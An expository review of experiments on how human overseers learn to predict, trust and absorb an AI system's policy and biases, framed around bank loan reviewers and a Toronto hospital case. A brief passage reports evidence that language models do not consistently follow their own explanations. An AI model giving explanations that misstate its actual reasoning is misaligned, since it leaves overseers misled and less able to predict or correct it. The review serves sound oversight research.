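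*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence that people learn from the outputs themselves, because some participants received no feedback. The model answered questions about photos by choosing from a list of 1,000 answers. Each online worker saw a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different photos. For the first 50 photos, some workers were shown the model's answer after each prediction. Nobody received this feedback for the last 50. On those, the workers who had received it earlier predicted the exact answer 51.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% for workers who had never received it.

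Workers could have gained about ten of those 30 points just by learning the model's most common answer to the question, since always giving that answer would have scored 31.4%. The other 20 must have come from noticing how the model's answers varied with the photos. For example, workers learned that the model answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time, and that it was bad at counting people and relied on the general layout of the scene. They could not have succeeded by giving true answers, because the researchers had paired photos and questions at random and most questions did not fit their photos.

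Chandrasekaran and colleagues also asked people to predict only whether the model would be right. Feedback raised their accuracy on this task from 62.7% to about 76%. Always predicting that the model would be right would have scored 58.3%. Explanations, which included heat maps of the image regions the model weighted most heavily, made no significant difference to either task. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

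### When people hardly learn to predict at all

People in some other experiments saw more outputs and did much worse. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used models that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The models were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for people. Participants guessed the model's output on a review, then edited the text and watched the output and the model's confidence change as they typed. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review over 30 reviews, so they saw the model's outputs on about 225 different texts.

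Without explanations, people still predicted only 53.1% of the outputs of a simple model that added up a weight for each word, and 57.1% of the outputs of BERT, an early language model. No explanation reliably improved these figures. Choosing cases freely had made software much better at copying models, but it did not do the same for people, probably because they couldn't keep track of so many words that each had a small effect.

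The participants had still learned something useful. One group working with BERT also saw highlighted words and a list of the words most strongly associated with each label. On test reviews without highlights, their edits reversed 31.6% of the model's outputs, compared with 12.4% for people who had received no explanations, but they predicted only 55.7% of outputs correctly. A reviewer at the bank could likewise know two or three facts that often change a decision, and even coach an applicant to get past the system, yet score poorly on a forward simulation test.

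People with a mistaken theory about a system can predict it less accurately than if they had simply assumed it was right. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether an image classifier would label photos as being about baseball. Participants saw three blocks of 20 photos and learned the classifier's answer after each prediction. The classifier was right on 14 photos in every block. People who saw only the photos averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 correct predictions in the three blocks. They identified about 98% of the photos correctly themselves, so they would have scored nearly 14 by predicting that the classifier would agree with them. They scored lower because they expected errors on the wrong photos.

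A second group did better in the later blocks, when each photo came with the four photos most similar to it according to the classifier's internal features. This group averaged 13.9 and then 14.3, barely above the score for assuming the classifier is always right. The extra photos also seemed to affect how people saw the original one. The group's own accuracy at recognizing baseball fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, while the other group's stayed at about 98%.

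### Predicting outputs without being able to state the rule

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, compared how well people could predict outputs with how well they could describe the rule behind them. They showed 200 people line charts that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Charts with a certain peak belonged to Class A, and charts with a certain valley belonged to Class B. The peak or valley took up 15% of the line and could appear anywhere on it, and random wiggles of similar size made it hard to spot. A heat map on the chart highlighted the part that had supposedly determined the output, but it didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley, so participants still had to work out the rule.

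The researchers generated the charts and outputs without a real AI model, which let them control exactly how accurate the heat maps were. In one group, the heat map covered the true feature completely. In the other three, they moved it sideways so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. Each participant made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, with each set split evenly between the two classes. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

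| Overlap between heat map and true feature | People | Average accuracy on the 20 test charts | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The group with fully correct heat maps (100%) was reliably above chance by the seventh training chart, while none of the others clearly rose above chance during training. On the test, the 70% and 55% groups did significantly worse than the 100% group, but the comparison between the 100% and 85% groups was inconclusive. Every group saw heat maps, so the experiment does not show how well people would have done from outputs alone. Misplaced heat maps might have made people's predictions worse by drawing attention to the wrong part of the line.

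The average of 69% combines very different scores. In the group with correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs, while many others stayed near 50%. Someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right, so we would expect fewer than one such score among 51 guessers. If a bank tested its reviewers and they averaged 69%, nearly half of them might be able to predict most of the system's outputs, and the average alone would not show it.

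Of those 23 accurate predictors, 12 named the rule, nine described a different pattern and two reported no pattern. An interviewer who relied on people's descriptions would therefore have missed almost half of the people who could predict the outputs. Descriptions could also overstate people's ability to predict. In the 85% group, only eight of the 17 people who named the rule predicted 16 or more outputs correctly.

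Baer and colleagues can't tell what people who predicted well but gave wrong descriptions had learned. These people may have associated shapes under the heat map with labels without recognizing this as the rule, or they may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words. Short answers were also coded imprecisely, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. Asking people whether they understood the AI was even less informative. In the 55% group, whose predictions were close to chance, 37% agreed that they understood it, compared with 59% in the group with correct heat maps.

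*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) suggests how people might predict an AI system without having a rule they could state. Its 340 participants each made 40 predictions, with feedback, about models that classified wines or mushrooms from six measurements. On some trials they saw an explanation of the model, either a decision tree or a list of weights, and on others they didn't. Participants who had studied a tree got about 75% to 79% right when they could see it but only 64% when they couldn't. Those who had studied weights did about as well with or without the list, and got 72% right on the wines without it.

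In interviews with a separate group of 24 students, some who had seen decision trees remembered the wrong cutoffs. Some who had seen weights ignored the exact numbers and remembered only which way each measurement pushed the decision. A loan reviewer might likewise come to feel that long-standing customers tend to get approved and heavy borrowers don't, and use that impression to predict decisions fairly well. The scores probably overstate how well people in general would predict, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check.

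### Predicting language models from their own explanations

Explanations have looked more useful in recent work on language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a slightly altered question. Participants predicted first without the model's own explanation of its original answer, then with it. The explanations improved predictions for both people and AI judges. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one, which had been more accurate to begin with. Explanations helped about as much when the model reasoned step by step before answering as when it justified its answer afterwards.

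These results may differ from the earlier ones because the explanations took a different form. A sentence such as "cheetahs are slower than cars" applies directly to a follow-up question about sports cars, while someone looking at a heat map has to work out what it implies for the next case. The test was also different, in that people had just seen the model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a close variant. The results therefore don't show what people would learn about a model's policy over hundreds of unrelated questions.

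Results from AI judges may not apply to people. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language models can predict another model's outputs without relying on the explanation they are given. The paper also cites evidence that language models do not consistently follow their own explanations when a question changes. A reviewer who trusted such an explanation could become worse at predicting the model.

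### Why the results differ so much

The table below compares the main results, except those from the language-model and chocolate-bar experiments. The last column gives the score someone could get without learning anything from the outputs.

| What people predicted | Outputs they saw | Average accuracy | Accuracy without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers to questions about photos | 50 | 51% | 21% |
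| Labels for film reviews and income records | 16 | 70% | 50% |
| Labels for hotel reviews, with free editing | up to about 225 | 53–57% | 50% |
| Labels for baseball photos, without similar photos | up to 60 | 64% in the last block | 70% |
| Labels for line charts, with correct heat maps | 20 | 69% | 50% |
| Labels for wines and mushrooms, with explanations on other trials | up to 40 | 64–72% | 50% |

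The number of outputs people saw explains almost none of the variation in their scores, since those who saw the most had one of the lowest scores. The number of features that affect an output explains more. People did fairly well when an output depended on one part of a chart or on six measurements, and badly when it depended on a long list of words. Similarly, in an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that Arora and colleagues cite, people could predict a model that estimated property prices from two features, but not one that used eight.

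In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn where a system errs. When the system chooses between two options, this is nearly the same skill as predicting its output, because someone who knows the right answer and expects the system to get it wrong also knows which output to expect. Bansal and colleagues found that what people learn depends on how many features the task has, how simply the system's errors can be described, and whether the system errs on all cases that fit the description or only some. Errors that follow a simple and consistent pattern are the easiest to learn.

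*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes the game that the researchers developed for such experiments. Players decide whether box-like objects are defective, with advice from an AI whose errors they initially know nothing about. Accepting the AI's answer earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, while players who work out the answer themselves earn nothing. Accepting is therefore profitable on average only when the AI is more than 80% likely to be right about that object. A player who accepts the advice on some kinds of object and refuses it on others has probably learned where the AI errs, even if they can't describe the pattern.

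Intuition can help or hurt people's predictions of a model's outputs. Most people can guess which words make a film review sound positive, and a model trained on such reviews is likely to use many of the same words. They have no similar intuition about what makes a hotel review fake. Intuition may have misled people about the baseball photos, since Glasgow and colleagues had earlier found that people tend to assume a classifier processes images somewhat as they do. Loan decisions are probably closer to the film reviews, because a human reviewer and a lending system are both likely to use income and debt.

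Feedback helped a great deal in the experiment with questions about photos, but people who predicted the baseball classifier also received feedback and hardly improved. Feedback seems to help mainly when there is a pattern people can notice. All these comparisons between experiments are tentative because the tasks differed in several ways. Only comparisons within an experiment, such as the one between workers with and without feedback, can isolate a cause.

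### From one session to thousands of outputs

These experiments lasted from about ten minutes to an hour and a half, and participants made between 16 and 100 predictions. A reviewer who checks 50 applications a day sees more than 10,000 outputs in a year. If people can predict a system after 20 outputs, a bank should assume that its reviewers eventually will too. Failure to predict it after 60 outputs doesn't show that reviewers never will, because they might still learn to do so after 6,000.

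There is little evidence about longer exposure. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier study of the model that answered questions about photos, reports that a researcher who specialized in such models predicted its successes and failures with 80% accuracy, without feedback. A computer-vision researcher who did not work on them was 60% accurate. Each figure comes from one person, and the specialist knew how such models work as well as what they tend to output. The nurse practitioner in Toronto who learned to predict a model's outputs is also a single case, though a more realistic one.

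Overseers may also learn more slowly than the participants did. Finding the pattern was the participants' main task, as in the rule-learning experiments, and many in these studies could earn a bonus for it. They also studied a system that stayed the same. A bank will probably update its system during the year, and some of what the reviewer has learned will then be out of date.

Even a reliable accuracy figure for a bank's own reviewers would not show how much hiding the outputs keeps from them on each application. Suppose the system approves half of all applications and a reviewer predicts 70% of its outputs correctly. The reviewer might be 70% confident in every prediction, in which case each hidden output still holds about 0.88 of its original one bit of information. Or the reviewer might be certain about 40% of the applications, where hiding the output would achieve nothing, and guess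 on the rest. This gives the same score because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

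## Whether overseers absorb the policy without noticing

If a reviewer correctly predicts the lending system's outputs, that shows only that they have *learned* its policy. They *trust* the system if they go along with the outputs they see. They have *adopted* its policy if their own judgments drift toward its systematic errors even when its outputs are hidden. Any of these can happen without the others. A reviewer in a hurry may accept every output without learning how the system decides. Another may pick up the system's leniency toward old customers without ever being able to predict its outputs.

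Adopting the AI's policy is probably the hardest of these for overseers to notice, because an adopted rule feels like their own judgment. To show that it has happened, researchers have to hide the outputs and compare people who used to see them with similar people who never did.

### The nurse practitioner in Toronto

The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto treats infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. The swelling often goes away by itself, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. To identify them, clinicians may order a nuclear scan, which exposes the child to radiation and can involve needles and a urinary catheter. Lauren Erdman, then a doctoral student at the hospital, built a model that uses ordinary ultrasound images to estimate the probability that a child will need surgery.

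Mandy Rickard, the nurse practitioner who leads the clinic for these children, sees up to 100 of them a month and also oversaw the model. According to SickKids, she began to anticipate how the model would categorize an ultrasound during its silent trial. Over three years, the share of children with hydronephrosis whom she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%. The hospital attributes her improved reading of ultrasounds directly to her repeated exposure to the model.

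*When the Model Trains You*, a case published in NEJM AI, describes two routes to an effect it calls *induced belief revision* (Medical Xpress, 2024). In the data-induced route, clinicians develop an unconscious intuition while collecting and labeling the data for a model. In the model-induced route, they come to anticipate a model's predictions on new cases after repeatedly seeing its inputs and outputs.

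The first way overseers can absorb the policy doesn't require them to see any outputs. A loan reviewer who spent months labeling old applications as good or bad would have studied the examples the system was trained on, and might share much of its policy before it made any decisions. Hiding the outputs would come too late, so a bank would do better to choose reviewers who took no part in the labeling.

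It is not obvious how a silent trial could have influenced Rickard. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a first trial that ran from August to December 2020. The clinical team treated patients as usual without access to the predictions, while a separate research team recorded them. But Rickard is both a clinician and an author of that paper, and the hospital describes her as overseeing the model, so she seems to have belonged to both groups. Neither account specifies which outputs she saw or when. Most likely, case-level blinding held, since the model's outputs did not inform any child's care, but policy-level blinding failed because of her research role.

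She may have learned about the policy in other ways. Nurse practitioners were among the people who assessed the software, and its screen showed the predicted probability of surgery and a heat map of the image regions that mattered most. Clinical experts on the project also agreed on how sensitive the model should be.

Accounts differ on how many people changed. Vicente and Matute's 2026 paper on warnings describes a change in a group of clinicians, and the hospital's summary refers to "clinical users". But every detail in the hospital's account is about Rickard alone, so the case is best treated as evidence about one person.

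Other silent trials may leave similar gaps. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in how researchers run these trials and a lack of clear guidelines. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "silent" what the clinicians knew.

### What else could have reduced the scans

A before-and-after comparison of one clinician leaves several explanations open. Rickard may have improved through experience alone. She saw up to 100 children a month, which is as many as 3,600 consultations over three years, and she could presumably find out which children later needed surgery.

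Rickard's patients may also have changed. In Kwong and colleagues' data, most obstructed kidneys with a recorded width measured more than 14 millimeters across the part that collects urine. The share of all measured kidneys above 14 millimeters was 41% in the model's training data, 30% in the first silent trial and 19% in the second. The 41% figure is rough because about half of the training records lack this measurement. If Rickard's patients had milder swelling over time, she would have ordered fewer scans even without the model's influence. The hospital's statement that nothing else in her practice changed doesn't rule this out.

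Working on the project may also have led clinicians to question routine scans, whatever the model predicted, because one of its aims was to reduce invasive testing. The first trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when families and clinicians may have been reluctant to arrange hospital procedures.

It would help to compare Rickard with a clinician who treated similar children in the same years without seeing the model's scores. It would also help to know which scans Rickard stopped ordering. If she had adopted the model's policy, they should mostly have been scans for children the model scored low, including any it scored too low.

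The model's early failure narrows down what Rickard could have learned from it. When the team tested the original model on patients from the first trial, it ranked obstructed kidneys above healthy ones no better than chance, and at the chosen cutoff it classified every kidney as obstructed. It failed mainly because it had been trained on JPEGs and the new images were in another format. Performance recovered once the team saved them as JPEGs. Nobody could learn when to skip a scan from a model that classifies every kidney as obstructed. If Rickard learned anything useful, she must have learned it from outputs the model produced when it was working properly, or from the labeling.

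The later policy was a fairly good one to absorb. *The Hydronephrosis Severity Index guides paediatric antenatal hydronephrosis management* (Erdman, Rickard and Drysdale) reports that at each of three other hospitals, the model identified at least 80% of the surgical cases and correctly ruled out surgery for more than half of the others. But a clinician who fully adopted the model's policy would also miss the surgical cases the model missed.

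### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

Controlled experiments can provide the comparison group that the Toronto case lacks. In their 2023 experiments, Vicente and Matute asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the others learned the reverse rule. The samples contained 80%, 70%, 60%, 40%, 30% or 20% dark cells, and an AI's label appeared above each one. The AI was right about five of these mixtures but always labeled the 40% samples positive. In effect, it used a cutoff between 30% and 40% when the correct cutoff was 50%.

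The error rates of 6% and 35% given earlier come from the second experiment, in which 199 people judged 60 samples. Everyone then judged another 25 samples without the AI. On the 40% samples, people who had used the AI still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for those who had worked alone throughout. This is bias inheritance, because the errors continued after people stopped seeing the AI's outputs.

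Some samples in the second set had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer, and the AI had never labeled them. People who had used the AI carried its leaning over to these samples, calling 58% of them positive, while people who had not used it called 43% positive.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to start looking carefully again after relying on a label, or that they may have learned a new criterion from the AI. The pattern of errors favors the second explanation. Samples with 60% dark cells are as close to an even split as those with 40%, yet people who had used the AI got only 2% of the 60% samples wrong after it was turned off. Inattention alone should have caused errors on both kinds, whereas a cutoff that had shifted toward the AI's would cause errors only on the 40% samples and would also make the even samples look positive.

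In the third experiment, practicing without the AI first did not protect people. One group of about 100 judged 40 samples alone and then 40 with the AI, while a second group did the reverse. Those who started alone got 7% of the critical samples wrong, so they knew how to do the task. With the AI, their error rate rose to 37%, the same rate as the group that had started with it.

The group that started with the AI went from 37% to 33% after losing it, not a significant fall. They also called 74% of the evenly split samples positive, compared with 53% in the other group. The experiment ended while the group that had practiced first was still using the AI, so it can't show whether early practice would have helped them recover after losing the AI.

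Noticing mistakes did not reliably prevent people from following them. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used the AI reported noticing errors in its recommendations, as did 81% of participants in the third. Some of these people may have resisted the errors they noticed, and individual error rates varied a great deal, so a minority may account for much of the average. A reviewer at the bank who can list several faults in the lending system may still have the same faults in their own judgment.

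These experiments can show whether people trust the AI while it is on and whether they still follow its policy after it is off, but not whether they could have predicted its outputs, because nobody asked them to. The unaided phase came right after the AI phase, so it is unclear whether the errors would last a week.

### Warnings and feedback

Warning overseers is much easier than hiding outputs from them. In the experiments mentioned earlier, from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute repeated the tissue task with different messages about the AI. The table gives error rates on the samples that the AI always got wrong. In the last row, participants received the warning but worked alone in both phases.

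| Experiment | Message about errors | First 60 samples, AI on | Next 25 samples, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people online) | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people online) | None | 35% | 24% |
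| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3, without AI | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 4% | 6% |

Warned participants had lower average error rates in every comparison, both while working with the AI and afterward. The effect was clearest in the second experiment. In the first, the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group with no message only in the later part of the AI phase, and error rates did not differ significantly between the two ways of describing the same accuracy.

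The third experiment is weaker evidence than its conclusion suggests. Vicente and Matute infer that the warning reduced inheritance because, once the AI was off, the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had worked alone, and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The warned group's lower error rate (15% versus 24%) is encouraging, especially after the second experiment, but it was still more than twice the 6% rate of people who had worked alone.

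None of the messages clearly reduced the spread of bias to evenly split samples. In the third experiment, both groups that had used the AI leaned toward its bias on these samples more than people who had worked alone. This would be a serious gap for a bank, since a reviewer's leaning matters most on borderline applications.

Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong wasn't enough either, because a reviewer also needs to know which applications it gets wrong. In the first experiment, people who received no message estimated that 22% of its recommendations were wrong. This was closer to the true figure of 17% than either informed group's estimate, but they still made the most errors on the critical samples.

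*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested a remedy that might seem better, feedback about outcomes, which lets people discover the errors for themselves. The participants were 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience. An AI labeled each of 60 fictitious patients as highly or only slightly sensitive to a new drug. The physicians decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were uninformative, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

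The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

The physicians' own decisions had made the labels look right. With those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 48% of the others, because more of the first group received the drug. The physicians also treated almost all the "highly sensitive" patients, so they had few untreated ones for comparison. This problem is worse for a loan reviewer, because if the reviewer follows the system and declines an applicant, nobody will find out whether that applicant would have repaid the loan.

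The labels stayed visible throughout this experiment, so it shows that physicians kept relying on a wrong classification, but not whether they would have continued to treat patients differently once the labels were gone.

### Influence that grows with repetition

In the tissue experiments, people saw the AI's label while they judged the sample. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants judged first. They saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The study measured adoption by the first answer, which the AI's output on that case could not have influenced.

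The AI had learned from 5,000 earlier human judgments, in which people answered "more sad" 53% of the time although the right figure was 50%. It amplified this bias and answered "more sad" about 65% of the time. New participants started with no bias on average. Over 300 trials with the AI, the first answers they gave, before seeing the AI's answer on each trial, shifted from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of 50 to 61.4% in the last, so the AI's policy influenced their judgments despite case-level blinding.

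Other participants saw answers from people instead of the AI, and some had false information about which they were seeing. Each of the four groups had 50 members.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Disagreements in which they changed their answer | "More sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | rose from 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | a person | 17% | rose from 50.5% to 55.3% |
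| People | AI | 32% | rose from 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | a person | 11% | 51.5% on average, no clear rise |

The results suggest that trust and adoption have partly different causes. People changed their answers about a third of the time when they believed they were disagreeing with an AI, whether or not they were. Trust depended more on that belief than on whether the answers came from the AI. People's first answers shifted most when the answers they saw came from the AI and they knew it.

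The human partners answered "more sad" only about 55% of the time, so they had much less bias to pass on than the AI did, and the result doesn't show that people inherently pick up bias more readily from AI systems than from each other. Glickman and Sharot also point out that an AI's answers are usually more consistent than a person's, which makes any pattern in them easier to learn. Reviewers at a bank would likewise learn a lending system's pattern more easily than a colleague's, and they would see far more of the system's decisions.

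A second task produced a similar drift. People estimated what percentage of moving dots were traveling to the right, and again gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In a follow-up study, 50 people worked only with the algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points. Their own estimates became about 5 points too high on average, so they had taken on about a fifth of the algorithm's error. The bias grew by roughly 1 point per block over five blocks.

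People did not recognize how much the biased algorithm had affected them. In the main version of this task, 120 people worked with an accurate algorithm, a biased one and a noisy one. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot measured equal effects. A reviewer's assurance that they pay little attention to an AI's outputs is therefore poor evidence that the outputs haven't influenced them.

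In both tasks, people kept seeing outputs between their judgments, so the results show that they adopted the policy during exposure, but not how long the effect lasts afterwards. In a third experiment, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. They only looked at the pictures, for 1.5 seconds at a time, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. Participants chose the White man 32% of the time beforehand and 38% afterwards, while the choices of people who looked at abstract patterns instead hardly changed.

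### When exposure teaches something useful

The same process can make people better at their work. When participants in the dot task worked with the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they still gave their estimates before seeing its answer.

*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains in a realistic task. In two field experiments, medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the second, one group had help from an AI for the first 15 of 30 practice cases and then worked alone. On the last 15 cases, this group's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than that of novices who had never had the AI's help.

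Another group saw only the AI's probability estimates during training, without the features that explained them. These novices later diagnosed 82% of scans correctly on their own, about five points more than the group without AI. They had learned something from the outputs alone that they could apply to new patients, so it is plausible that Rickard gained skill in Toronto as reported, though her case can't prove the cause. An experienced clinician, however, has less to learn than these beginners did.

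People who are more accurate overall can still be worse at part of the task. In the first experiment, novices who had AI only during training got 71% of cases right afterwards, compared with 68% for those who never had it. They raised fewer false alarms but also seemed to miss more cancers. The share they caught fell by about five points, though this result was statistically borderline. That would have been a bad trade if the AI's task had been to clear healthy patients and the novices' task had been to catch the cancers it missed.

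He and colleagues also measured whether the novices made the same errors as one another, which matters when doctors seek second opinions. They simulated panels in which a third novice broke any tie between the first two. Panels of novices who had used AI early in practice came closer to the accuracy expected from independent errors than panels of novices without AI. Using AI only during training did not have this benefit.

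Oversight still depends on how often people repeat the AI's errors, and exposure could make them repeat more of those errors even while it improves their overall accuracy. Suppose the bank's system gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time, with errors unrelated to the system's, will catch 85 of those and wrongly object to 135 of the system's 900 correct decisions. After a year of exposure, the reviewer might be right 90% of the time but share half of the system's errors. Their wrong objections would fall from 135 to 50, but they would catch only 50 of the system's 100 errors. The reviewer would look more accurate to the bank, even though 35 more bad decisions would get through.

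## Deciding whether to withhold the system's reasoning

In the tissue experiments, people adopted an AI's errors after seeing only a label above each sample. A bank reviewer who sees "decline" without the system's stated reasoning is in much the same position. Before withholding the reasoning, the bank needs to know how much the output alone sways people and how much more the reasoning would sway them. It also has to consider that reasoning sometimes exposes a mistake that the decision alone would not.

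### How far one number can move a judgment

Anchoring works even with numbers that carry no information. In a 1974 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The estimates differed by 20 points, more than a third of the 55-point difference between the anchors.

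Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. In 2006 Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave sentences of about eight months on average, compared with about five months for those who rolled a low one.

Unlike a dice roll, an AI's output usually contains information, so someone who shifts their judgment toward it may be acting sensibly. Researchers therefore measure how far people shift and treat how far they *should* shift as a separate question.

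Suppose the lending system reports each applicant's chance of default instead of a label. The reviewer reads an application and puts the chance at 10%, then sees the system's figure of 30% and settles on 20%. The *weight of advice* is the distance the reviewer moved, as a share of the distance to the advice:

*w* = (*F* − *I*)/(*A* − *I*).

Here *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, so *w* = (20 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the reviewer ignored the system's advice, 1 if the reviewer adopted it, and negative if the reviewer moved away from it. It is undefined if the initial estimate already matched the advice.

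Rearranging the formula gives *F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*, so the reviewer's final error is the same weighted average of the reviewer's initial error and the system's error. If this applicant's true chance of default is 10%, the reviewer started with no error and ended with half of the system's 20-point error.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people gave other people's advice an average weight of about 0.3. In other studies it cites, the weight was about 0.45 for advice from an algorithm and 0.54 for an AI's estimates of cancer risk shown to general practitioners.

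### What happened to pathologists' estimates

Rosbach and colleagues measured how an AI's estimates influenced those of 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with the AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images.

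The average weight was 0.51. It was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. The AI improved the estimates overall. Without the countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But many treatment decisions depend on whether a sample passes a threshold. With a threshold of 25% tumor cells, there were 67 cases in which someone followed the AI across the line, which corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and made a right answer wrong in 38.

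The figure of 0.51 probably overstates the AI's influence. To keep every value between 0 and 1, the researchers used a modified formula, |*F* − *I*|/(|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|), which ignores the direction of the change. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers even without an AI's influence. Suppose a pathologist says 40% the first time and 50% the second, for no particular reason, and the AI's figure happens to be 60%. The formula gives 0.5, as if the AI had moved the estimate halfway to its own. If the second answer were 30%, further from the AI's figure, the formula would still give 0.25.

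A regression on the same data, which does take direction into account, gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and the pathologist's own first estimate 0.55. Even the 0.44 may be somewhat high, because the AI's figure and the pathologist's second estimate both depend on what is in the image and would be related even if the pathologist had ignored the AI. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much to subtract.

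Besides giving a number, the AI's display marked the cells that the AI had detected and showed typical examples to explain its prediction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the output from that of the explanation.

### A label with nothing attached

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence on the effect of an output alone. Participants used facts such as absences and past failures to predict whether students would pass or fail a course. Beside each student's record, they saw an AI's prediction of "pass" or "fail", without reasons.

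In the first experiment, 47 people practiced on 15 students and then judged 36 more. The researchers had secretly reversed the AI's correct predictions for eight of those 36. With 10 seconds per student, people disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time. With 25 seconds, the longest time allowed, they disagreed 67% of the time. More time seems to help people reject wrong predictions, though the trend was only just statistically significant.

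The second experiment, with 479 people, included a group that judged the same students without seeing the AI's predictions. When the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, this group was right 61.8% of the time. People who had the same 25 seconds but saw the prediction were right only 37.5% of the time.

Giving people the longer time and also telling them that the AI's confidence was low raised this to 43.8%, which recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

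None of this showed in overall accuracy, which was between 61% and 62% in every group because the label helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

### Is it a bias to follow good advice?

The behavioral economist Jason Collins thinks "anchoring bias" is the wrong name for these results. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025), he points out that Rastogi and colleagues told participants the AI was 85% accurate and arranged the practice cases to match, but the AI was right on only about 60% of the later cases. Participants who believed what they had heard and seen had good reason to follow the AI, even if doing so made their decisions worse.

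If a system is right 85% of the time and pass and fail are equally likely, someone who disagrees with it should override it only when their own reading of the evidence makes them more than 85% sure. A person who is 70% sure that a student will fail should still accept the system's prediction of a pass.

The same reasoning applies to the weight of advice. If the reviewer's errors and the system's errors are unrelated and average out to zero, the weight that gives the most accurate final estimates is

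*w* = σ²ᵣ/(σ²ᵣ + σ²ₛ),

where σᵣ and σₛ are the typical sizes of the reviewer's and the system's errors. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, close to what the pathologists used. If the reviewer's errors are typically twice as large, the best weight is 0.8, and a reviewer who moves only halfway is relying on the system too little. Collins argues that this is the more common problem. He reanalyzed data from a 2018 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues and found that people who could change ten of a model's forecasts made them less accurate.

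One reply is that we can distinguish sensible reliance from anchoring by looking at cases where the advice was wrong. Someone who uses advice well should give it less weight when they have reason to doubt it, whereas anchoring shifts people's estimates regardless. The pathologists showed both to some degree, as they often recognized bad advice but still moved toward it. In the regression, they gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

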